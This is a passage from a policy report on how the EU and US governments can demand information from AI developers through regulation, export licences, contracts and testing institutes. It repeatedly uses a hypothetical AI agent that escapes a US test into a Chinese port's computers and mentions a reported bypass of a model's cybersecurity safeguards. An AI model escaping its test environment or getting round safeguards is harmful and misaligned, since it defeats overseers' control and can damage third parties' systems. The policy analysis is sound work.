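The Commission can therefore require OpenAI to explain an incident, while no federal statute specifically lets the US government do so. American officials probably still have better technical information on what several companies' models can do, because they test those models before release under voluntary agreements. But the Commission may end up with more complete information on incidents, because it has a right to answers. If an American regulator signed a confidentiality arrangement, the US government could even obtain from the Commission information that it cannot demand at home.

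The Trump administration opposes foreign regulation of American technology companies and believes it slows innovation. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance said that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. That August, Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. A White House official dismissed the French proposal at the G7 as vague and bureaucratic.

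The Commission replies that the Union has a sovereign right to regulate its own market and that the same rules apply to every provider, including Mistral. The Europeans have the better argument on discrimination, because the thresholds depend on computing power, not nationality, even if most of the models above them are American. The American argument about security is stronger. An office that can demand the weights of every leading model would be an attractive target for spies, and its protections have not yet been tested.

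The US government can also block the Commission in practice. On 12 June 2026 it barred non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS. Under such an order, a company could not lawfully give most European evaluators the access that Article 92 requires. A developer can also keep a model out of Europe, as Meta did with some of its Llama models in 2024, and the Act then gives the Commission much less power over that model.

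If Beijing doubted Washington's account of the agent in the Chinese port and asked the European Union to vouch for the American company, the Commission could not forward the company's report, because it has no confidentiality arrangement with China that covers AI. It could state facts that are not confidential, such as whether and when the company had notified it, and it could say whether its own evaluators had examined the model.

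The Commission can offer China a second account, which the company gives to European officials under threat of a fine. If that account contradicted the American one, Beijing would know that something was wrong. The Commission could not promise that the company would stop the agent, because it can take a model off the European market but has no authority over a test in California. It would also risk a quarrel with Washington by speaking to China about an American company.

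## Export licences as a source of leverage

No American statute specifically requires an AI developer to explain an incident in a foreign port, but the US government controls the export licences that the AI industry wants. A chip maker needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before it can ship its most advanced chips to many countries. BIS can refuse the licence, so a company that wants the sale will usually accept duties that Congress never wrote into law, such as reporting on its customers.

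The company also has little chance of escaping those duties in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind the licences, exempts BIS from the law that companies normally use to challenge agency decisions. xAI could ask a judge to suspend California's training data law, but a chip maker that objects to a licence condition can argue little more than that BIS exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. The chip maker will probably also need another licence soon, which gives it a further reason to comply.

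### What BIS can ask for

Before approving a sale, BIS may require the buyer to sign a statement of what it will use the goods for and where. The seller must keep its records for five years, and American officials can visit the buyer before or after delivery to check the statement. Visits in China require the commerce ministry's cooperation. BIS can also add conditions to a particular sale, such as barring certain people from the building.

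A wilful breach can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. BIS can also cut a company off from American goods, which some companies fear more. In 2017 the Chinese telecoms manufacturer ZTE admitted to illegal shipments to Iran and agreed to a penalty of up to $1.19 billion. It told US officials that it had disciplined the employees involved, but it had paid nearly all of them their full bonuses. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years, and within weeks ZTE stopped its main operations.

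The US Commerce Department lifted its export ban on ZTE in July 2018, after the company paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted a compliance team chosen by the department for ten years. Few governments could place monitors inside a foreign company for a decade. But President Trump had also intervened, saying that the ban was costing too many jobs in China, so ZTE's punishment depended partly on relations between the two countries.

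### One inspection instead of many licences

BIS created the validated end-user (VEU) programme in 2007 so that trusted buyers abroad could receive certain goods without a licence for each shipment. In October 2024 it opened the programme to data centres. An operator that wanted American chips applied once, and officials from several departments examined the whole site.

Suppose an operator in India wanted 5,000 chips over two years. Its application had to describe the chips, their intended use, its customers, its building and network security, the sources of its other equipment, and how it would keep out people and companies under US restrictions. The operator had to agree to visits by US officials, and BIS could ask the Indian government for assurances about the technology's security. After approval, the chips could arrive without individual licences, but the operator had to keep reporting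 to BIS, which could withdraw the approval at any time. An operator halfway through its order would therefore have a strong reason to report honestly.

In January 2025 BIS split the scheme in two, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). "Universal" approval let a company from the United States or a close ally build data centres in many countries, while "national" approval covered a single country. Both set security standards and limited chip numbers. An American company with universal approval had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and at least three-quarters in the United States and 18 allied countries combined. It could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group, such as India.

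BIS does not appear to have announced any approvals under the data-centre scheme, and it abolished the scheme in November 2026. The older, general VEU programme survives, but its approvals have not proved secure. In August 2025 BIS gave the South Korean chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix 120 days' notice that their factories in China would lose VEU status. It did not accuse either company of breaking the programme's conditions. Both later got annual permission to bring in equipment.

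### Microsoft and G42

The fullest test of this leverage over AI companies began before the data-centre scheme existed and involved G42, an Abu Dhabi company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). G42 had used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and owned shares in Chinese technology firms. In January 2024 the chairman of the US House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting exports to it. G42 wanted American chips, so it sold its Chinese investments and promised to remove the Chinese equipment.

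In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, developed with the American and UAE governments. Despite its name, the agreement is binding between the companies, which promised to follow American and international rules on trade, security and the responsible use of AI. G42 accepted checks on who its customers were, and Microsoft took on much of the responsibility for making sure that G42 complied.

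Microsoft could check much of what G42 did because it ran the cloud that G42's services used and had a seat on G42's board. Smith told Reuters that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London, so it would not depend on a court in the UAE. Both governments therefore relied on Microsoft to police a company in which it had invested $1.5 billion. Microsoft had good reason to do this properly because it needed export licences too, but reporting a serious breach would have damaged its investment. The full agreement is not public, and leading House Republicans complained in 2024 that they had not been properly briefed on it.

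The licences gave Washington more direct leverage. In late 2024 the US government let Microsoft send advanced chips to a data centre Microsoft ran in the UAE. Press reports said the licence required Microsoft to keep out staff of certain organisations, including those based in China. By November 2025 Microsoft had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's A100 chips in the country and a licence for the equivalent of 60,400 more. That month the Commerce Department also approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips directly to G42, on condition that the company met strict security and reporting requirements.

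Since July 2026, a BIS rule has let the UAE government and a list of approved companies, including Microsoft, receive advanced chips without a licence. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are also on the list, but their approval lasts only 270 days and expires on 6 April 2027, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026). To stay approved after that, the two must become "U.S. companies" or apply to BIS, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026).

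G42 went from a possible target of sanctions to a trusted buyer in about two and a half years, and American conditions clearly changed its conduct. Other governments have learned little from this, because the assurances went to Washington and Abu Dhabi, and neither has published a report on how well G42 kept its promises.

### A worldwide rule that nobody enforced

The January 2025 changes to the VEU scheme were part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published a week before leaving office. The rule would have required licences to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with easy terms for the 18 allies, caps on the number of chips for most other countries, and a near-total ban on sales to China and other countries under US arms embargoes.

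The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced models for the first time. A company would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order on reporting. Models whose weights anyone could download were exempt. A developer could still have let foreign customers use a model on American servers, since the control applied to moving the weights.

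Companies and several allied governments objected. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It remained in the regulations, without effect, for another 18 months.

The Trump administration preferred separate deals. On a visit to the Gulf that same month, the president agreed an AI framework with the UAE. In return for chips, the UAE promised to match its domestic investment in AI infrastructure with investment in the United States, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026). BIS's reasons for the July 2026 rule went well beyond data-centre security. They included the UAE's help during the war with Iran and more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States, according to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026).

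Companies that aren't on the approved list have to ask BIS for an advisory opinion, and National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls that process undefined. The rule also promises favourable treatment of applications involving MGX, a state-backed investment firm. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) recounts that MGX had used a digital currency from a Trump family-linked company to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify. Whatever the reason for the MGX clause, a third country can't treat a place on the American list as proof that a company is secure.

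The conditions on chip exports to China have been partly financial. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain Chinese sales. In January 2026 BIS began considering applications for somewhat more powerful chips, up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. The seller had to show that the sales would not leave American customers short, send no more than half as many chips to China as it sold at home, and have an independent American laboratory test the chips. The buyer had to show how it would prevent unauthorised remote use. These conditions made the sellers disclose more about their trade, but nothing about what Chinese developers did with the chips.

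### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies that could not buy American chips could still rent them. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore lawfully train a model in Malaysia on chips that could not lawfully be shipped to Shanghai.

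On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule to narrow this gap, and it took effect three days later. It also formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights. The new rule has two main parts, one on countries and one on customers.

| | Shipments to five countries | Data centres that serve restricted customers |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Anywhere |
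| When a licence is needed | For advanced chips generally | When the supplier knows that companies from China, Macau or another embargoed country will get more than 12 million units of computing power |
| Main exemption | Recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States | Computing used only to recommend products or content |
| Price of the exemption | Monthly reports to BIS | A filing to BIS on the customer, the computing power and the checks made |

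BIS measures chips in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000.

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

This is a small cluster by the standards of frontier AI. Even at full speed, 750 such chips would take about two years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule should therefore cover any Chinese frontier training on American chips in foreign data centres. Splitting the work among several linked sites does not avoid the limit, because BIS counts them together. A Chinese company might stay under the limit by renting small blocks from unconnected operators, but it would struggle to train one large model that way.

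Of these rules, the exemption for American companies comes closest to a direct trade of permission for disclosure. If Microsoft's chip supplier delivers 2,000 H100s to a Microsoft data centre in Malaysia on 10 February 2027, nobody needs a licence. But by 1 March, the first business day of the next month, the supplier must report the companies involved, their ultimate parents, any other end users, the destination, the date, the product, the quantity and the TPP, which is about 32 million here. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists these items, none of which concerns what the chips are for, so BIS would know that Microsoft had the chips but not whether it was training a frontier model on them.

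The customer rule goes further by requiring a supplier to find out who uses the data centre. The supplier must get information on the centre's own customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls a customer. If the centre will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A data centre in Europe with no duty to BIS may therefore have to disclose customer information to keep buying chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to include audit, suspension and termination rights in their contracts, which would pass the duty on to their customers.

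The rule also affects chips already in place. Centres that were serving restricted customers on a large scale before publication must get a licence within 90 days, or by 17 February 2027. Those that do not will face limits on future supplies. BIS also claims that an older rule always covered centres where a Chinese company was the main remote user, and it invites anyone who broke that rule to come forward. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about past arrangements contestable. Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice have a fair complaint, and some may hesitate to volunteer information that officials could treat as a confession.

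### An order to switch off a model

Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, two models the company had released that week. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone instead of trying to sort its customers by nationality.

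Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a limited group with some of those safeguards removed. Anthropic said the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's limits on cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written case. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

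A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued an "export control directive", but the government did not publish its legal reasoning. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can tell a company by private letter that a particular export needs a licence, as it did with Nvidia, so the directive may have been such a letter. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. That would explain why the order covered Anthropic's own staff. The order is harder to reconcile with BIS's old view that a foreigner who only uses software on an American server, without receiving any code, has not received an export.

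The order imposing the controls came ten days after Trump had made prior government scrutiny of new models voluntary. By 1 July the department had lifted the controls and Anthropic had restored access. Anthropic presumably had to persuade officials that its safeguards were good enough, but no published standard specifies what it had to show. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported that the government had still not explained the restriction to the company. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (Gulf News, *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*).

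The administration took a less formal approach with OpenAI, asking it to hold back GPT-5.6, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Such a request needs no legal instrument. The government published neither a test that OpenAI had to pass nor a decision ending the matter, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI fixed something or officials changed their minds.

The June order, which the government justified on national security grounds, also kept foreign officials from testing Anthropic's two models for nearly three weeks.

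### How much the lever can move

An export licence applies only when something crosses a border or reaches a foreigner. A developer that buys its chips in the United States and trains and tests an agent there exports nothing. Most of the 2026 incidents began in tests. If such an agent escaped into a Chinese port's computers, American officials would have no clear right to its logs under the export rules. The June order affected American customers only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreigners.

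BIS could partly close this gap by asking for more in return for access to foreign markets. For example, it could require companies that supply American-owned data centres in the five countries to include incident reports in their monthly reports. This would not need an act of Congress, and companies such as Microsoft and Google would have a strong reason to agree. But the duty would fall mainly on chip suppliers and data-centre owners. A developer that rents computing power might never have to commit to anything unless BIS extended the duty to developers through their contracts.

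Duties of this kind also last only as long as an administration wants them to. The diffusion rule was abandoned four months after it was published, and the June order took effect within hours. Such speed is useful in an emergency, but it is a disadvantage for a government trying to reassure another over years, because the next commerce secretary could drop the conditions on which its promise would rest.

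The reports go to BIS, and other states have no right to see them. The 2018 Act keeps licence information from the public unless the secretary of commerce decides that releasing it is in the national interest. A secretary might use that exception to share information with Beijing in a crisis, but the monthly reports would show Nvidia's sales to each customer, and the company would fight to keep those secret. China is also the main target of the rules, so it would have little reason to be reassured by a system designed to limit its computing power, even if the figures were accurate.

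Countries that host data centres can inspect them and check their electricity bills without asking the United States. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If Malaysia shared its totals, China and the United States would both have a count that neither had produced.

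This leverage depends on buyers wanting American chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world risked breaking American export rules, which suggests that it already saw them as a way for buyers to avoid American controls. Later that year Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the Nvidia chips that Washington had agreed to sell them. An operator in Brazil that could get equally good chips from Huawei might buy those rather than hand over its customer files to get American ones. The United States loosened its satellite licences for a similar reason, once foreign companies could sell the same pictures.

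Better Chinese chips would weaken Washington's hold over foreign data centres much more than its hold over American developers. Anthropic would have had to obey the June order whatever chips it used. But if its foreign customers could switch to a Chinese model of the same quality, each week of such an order would cost the company more, and Washington would find it harder to keep it in force.

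## Government contracts and national-security partnerships

An AI developer that needs no export licence may still want to sell to the government, and a contract can impose duties on the developer much as a licence can.

### What a customer can ask for

The US Defense Department's procurement rules already include a standard contract clause on cyber incidents (252.204-7012). A contractor that holds sensitive defence information must report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it, keep copies of the affected computers' contents for at least 90 days, and let the department examine them. The clause allows the department to share the company's information with organisations that the incident might affect or that could help, and to release it for national security purposes, but it does not mention foreign governments.

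Like the securities rules on cyber incidents, the clause protects the contractor's own systems, so the 72-hour reporting deadline might never apply if a contractor's AI agent broke into a Chinese port's systems. A clause covering what a contractor's agents do to other people's systems would close that gap, and American agencies could ask for one in their next contracts.

Agencies can also ask for documents. Since December 2025, the White House budget office has told agencies that buy language models to obtain the developer's usage policy and a model card, a short account of how the developer built and tested the model. This guidance comes from a presidential order against "woke" AI, so its main purpose is to check for political bias. The office also tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

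Classified work requires a security clearance. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A cleared company has to report suspicious contacts and changes in foreign ownership, and its cleared employees sign a lifelong promise not to disclose what they learn.

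Security clearance allows some kinds of testing that a company could not do alone. From 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, tested in a Top Secret setting whether Anthropic's Claude models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that was safe to share, and the company used it to build a filter for dangerous conversations that it could not have designed without the government. In early tests on artificial conversations, the filter sorted about 96 percent correctly. The government also learned something about Claude that it could not publish.

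### The agreements with CAISI

The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, buys nothing from the developers. It offers them expert testing in return for early access to their models.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the first two. It also said that developers often gave it versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none, and that the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

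The government announced these agreements in press releases without publishing their texts, so outsiders have to infer the confidentiality terms from general law. The Trade Secrets Act applies to CAISI's staff as it does to other federal officials. If the agreements are the type federal laboratories commonly use for joint research, the government must also protect the company's secrets and may withhold the test results for up to five years.

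The American institute, now called CAISI, planned from the start to share with its British counterpart, UK AISI. It said in 2024 that the two would work together on safety suggestions for Anthropic and OpenAI, and late that year they jointly tested a model from each company and published reports. Britain also has its own memoranda with both companies, published in 2025 and not legally binding, so it does not depend on CAISI to pass on what they disclose. The announcements offered no such arrangement to rival states.

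Since the agreements are voluntary, a company can presumably leave or stop sending models, but doing so might be unwise. The administration showed in June that it could keep Anthropic's models from foreigners and persuade OpenAI to delay a release, and a company that had just stopped cooperating with CAISI could expect less sympathy from the administration.

In a blueprint published that month, OpenAI proposed making the tests compulsory. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that under the proposal CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so a backlog at the small office would not hold up releases. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests.

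The developers signed with a technical office in the Commerce Department, but that office's ties to the White House have since grown closer. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would go to work there. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Some think this could bring the centre more money and attention. Critics fear that officials might alter or suppress its findings to suit the industry, and a foreign government would have the same worry about any finding that cleared an American company.

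### "All lawful uses"

The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is an example of the government using a contract to press a developer. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring its AI into the department's work. Its usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for ordinary customers, and by January 2026 it permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person making the decision.

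In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include that term. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept two, on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons alone, and that existing law had not foreseen what AI could do with data on Americans. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

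At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the other that it was essential to it. The Act, which also contains the survey power that Biden used, lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers'. But under the regulations a supplier may refuse an order if the buyer will not accept its usual terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were such terms. The Pentagon never invoked the Act, so no court had to rule on that argument.

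Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the 27th President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company, even if unrelated to defence. Formal letters followed on 4 March. The same morning Emil Michael of the Pentagon sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

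The ban also interrupted work on safety. According to the California court's order, the NNSA issued stop-work orders to Anthropic and told its own teams to pause projects that used the company's models. It is unclear whether the nuclear filter was affected, but the NNSA was the agency best placed to judge what information about warheads Claude could provide.

### Arguments on both sides

The Pentagon argues that the armed forces answer to elected leaders and the law, and that a supplier should not add its own rules. Michael said Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if officials called it in real time, which would be little use to a commander under attack. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), stressing the operational uncertainty when a supplier of critical AI keeps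 control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic's supporters reply that the Pentagon could have bought from someone else. In October, 17 former national security officials asked the appeals court to reconsider the case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their warning that no company can promise safe products "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". The officials also thought the Pentagon had decided first and found its reasons later.

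A government can reasonably refuse a product if it dislikes the terms, and even the judge who ruled for Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon could choose its own supplier. But forbidding a contractor to use Claude for its payroll is much harder to defend, because soldiers' safety does not depend on that choice of software.

OpenAI's position also weakens the Pentagon's argument. Broadband Breakfast reports that, according to OpenAI, its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Outsiders cannot tell whether these limits are as firm as Anthropic's without seeing the full contracts, but the Pentagon did not designate OpenAI a risk.

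### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, which sent the case to two courts. The courts reached opposite results, largely because the statutes define a supply chain risk differently.

| | Procurement law for the military (section 3252 of Title 10) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (section 4713 of Title 41) |
|---|---|---|
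| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco had blocked the designation in March, writing that if the Pentagon was worried, it "could just stop using Claude", as The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports. In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing. The Pentagon had warned in its four-page justification that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Lin found that Anthropic could not, because a model already on military systems is a fixed file that the company cannot access or change.

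Judge Gregory Katsas of the appeals court wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department thought it had paid for, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought them irrelevant under this law. This reasoning applies better to future models than to those already installed. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before use, and Judge Lin noted that the official record did not explain why those tests would miss the problem.

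The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to grant a rehearing because, in three major cases since 2018, it has reversed panels that sided with the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

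The Pentagon has not softened its position. On 20 November, Michael called Anthropic "definitely" a supply chain risk and said the department did not use Claude for war or supply chain activities, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### How much pressure a contract carries

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to a Bloomberg figure quoted in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over eight quarters.

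$200 million ÷ 8 = $25 million a quarter

$25 million ÷ $16.8 billion = about 0.15 percent

Anthropic now earns as much in a little over a day as the agreement is worth over its two years. Its government contracts together bring in less than 1 percent of its revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, which relays a Reuters report on the company's share prospectus.

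The designation threatened far more than the contract, because it also affected Anthropic's other customers. The company told the appeals court that, by its own estimate, it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April the judges called the financial risk "relatively contained" and declined to suspend the designation. On 19 November, with the designation still in force, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on the Nasdaq, about 400 times the value of the Pentagon agreement, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

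Other developers are more exposed to government pressure. SpaceX, which owns xAI, told investors that good relations with US government agencies were critical to its business. It also launches satellites for the Pentagon, so it would find a Pentagon demand much harder to refuse.

This suggests that a contract cannot make a rich developer give up something it regards as a principle. The Pentagon, though, was asking for freedom to use Claude and never made further disclosure a condition. A duty to report incidents would be a much smaller concession, and Anthropic has already reported some of its own incidents. But the duty would last only as long as the contract. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic in March, and any reporting clause in them would probably have ended too.

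### What the Pentagon knows and cannot tell

In most AI incidents the company holds the logs and the government has to ask for them, but in military use the government holds them. Anthropic supplies Claude to the Pentagon but cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk scores that the national-security version of Claude gives them. It therefore could not tell another state what the American armed forces had done with Claude.

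The Pentagon could commit its AI contractors to transparency towards other states, but much of the information would be classified. It is a crime for an official to give classified information to a foreign government without approval. The United States has standing agreements for sharing classified information with its allies, but not with China.

A US president can override secrecy when it seems worthwhile. In the three months before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American officials showed Chinese officials intelligence on the Russian troops at the border and asked them to help prevent a war. According to the New York Times, the Chinese officials did not believe the warnings and passed some of the information to Moscow. Few intelligence officers would want to take the same risk with the logs of a military AI system.

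Suppose the agent in the Chinese port runs on Claude. Beijing will probably first ask whether it belongs to the American armed forces, and reasonably so, because Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations. Anthropic can check its commercial customers but not the Pentagon. The Pentagon could deny that the agent was its own. But if it denied only the operations it did not carry out, its silence about the others would reveal that it was responsible for them, so armed forces usually refuse to comment in both cases.

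### The supplier as the rival sees it

Press reports say the American military used Anthropic's model Claude to support the bombing of Iran in 2026, and Al Jazeera reported that Claude was used in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. A Chinese official who read these reports would have reason to treat Anthropic as a military supplier and to judge its account of an incident accordingly.

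The officials who would speak for the companies have the same problem. The director of national intelligence heads the Super Intelligence Force, and Michael helps lead it, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, runs the voluntary tests under Trump's June order. In 2025 China publicly accused the NSA of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time. Beijing is unlikely to accept an NSA test as proof that an American model is safe.

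The United States judges Chinese companies in much the same way. The Pentagon keeps a public list of firms it considers Chinese military companies, and in January 2025 it added Tencent, which develops AI models and owns the messaging service WeChat. Tencent called the listing a mistake. If the United States distrusts Tencent because of its alleged military links, it can hardly expect China to ignore American developers' contracts with the Pentagon.

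Defence work can also help a government reassure other states. Officials who have tested a model in a classified laboratory know more about it than officials who rely on the company's description, so their assurances are better informed. Anthropic's refusal might even help its reputation abroad, since a company that went to court against the Pentagon is clearly not just an arm of it. But the refusal covered surveillance of Americans and weapons without human control, not spying on China, which the policy permitted.

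One option would be to separate civil from military use, as India did with its nuclear plants. Under a deal with the United States, it agreed in 2006 to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under IAEA safeguards and keep the other eight outside them. A developer could likewise open its commercial service to outside checks and exclude its government models. Anthropic already has separate models for national security customers.

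The division would be harder to police than India's, because a reactor stays where it is, while an army can run a copy of a commercial model on its own computers. Still, the developer could use its logs to show that nobody had reached the port through its commercial service. Beijing would have no such evidence about the copies on military computers, and those copies would probably worry it more.

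## Government testing institutes and the checking of company claims

Before a government vouches to another state for an AI company's claim, it needs some way to check whether the claim is true. Nuclear inspectors can weigh a company's uranium, but with AI, the method of checking depends on the claim.

| Company's claim | Access a check needs | People and equipment |
|---|---|---|
| The model can or cannot do something dangerous | The model, ideally with its safeguards off | Specialists in the danger, such as hackers or biologists, and computing power for many attempts |
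| Training used certain data and a certain amount of computing | Logs, code, data and copies of the model saved during training | Engineers who have trained large models, and a cluster on which to repeat parts of the run |
| Safeguards are in place | The product, the filters behind it and the staff who respond to alarms | Testers who try to break the safeguards, and auditors who can read internal records |
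| An incident happened as described | The models involved, their logs, company staff and the victim's records | Investigators who can get through thousands of very long logs |

### Money, staff and the right to ask

In the West, most of this work would fall to UK AISI, the American testing body CAISI and the EU's AI Office. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article from September 2026, puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million (almost $90 million) and CAISI's at $10 million, while Lee and Hedlin put CAISI's at $15 million. AISI therefore has six to nine times as much money as CAISI to examine models that mostly come from American companies. In October the British government promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

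| | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About £66 million a year | $10 million or $15 million a year | About €9 million on offer in 2025 for outside technical help |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | A small team that works with experts from other agencies | More than 125 in 2025, for all of the office's work |
| Computing power | Priority access to public supercomputers | Works with the Energy Department's laboratories | May use the provider's own machines |
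| Legal right to a model | None | None | Yes, for models on the EU market |

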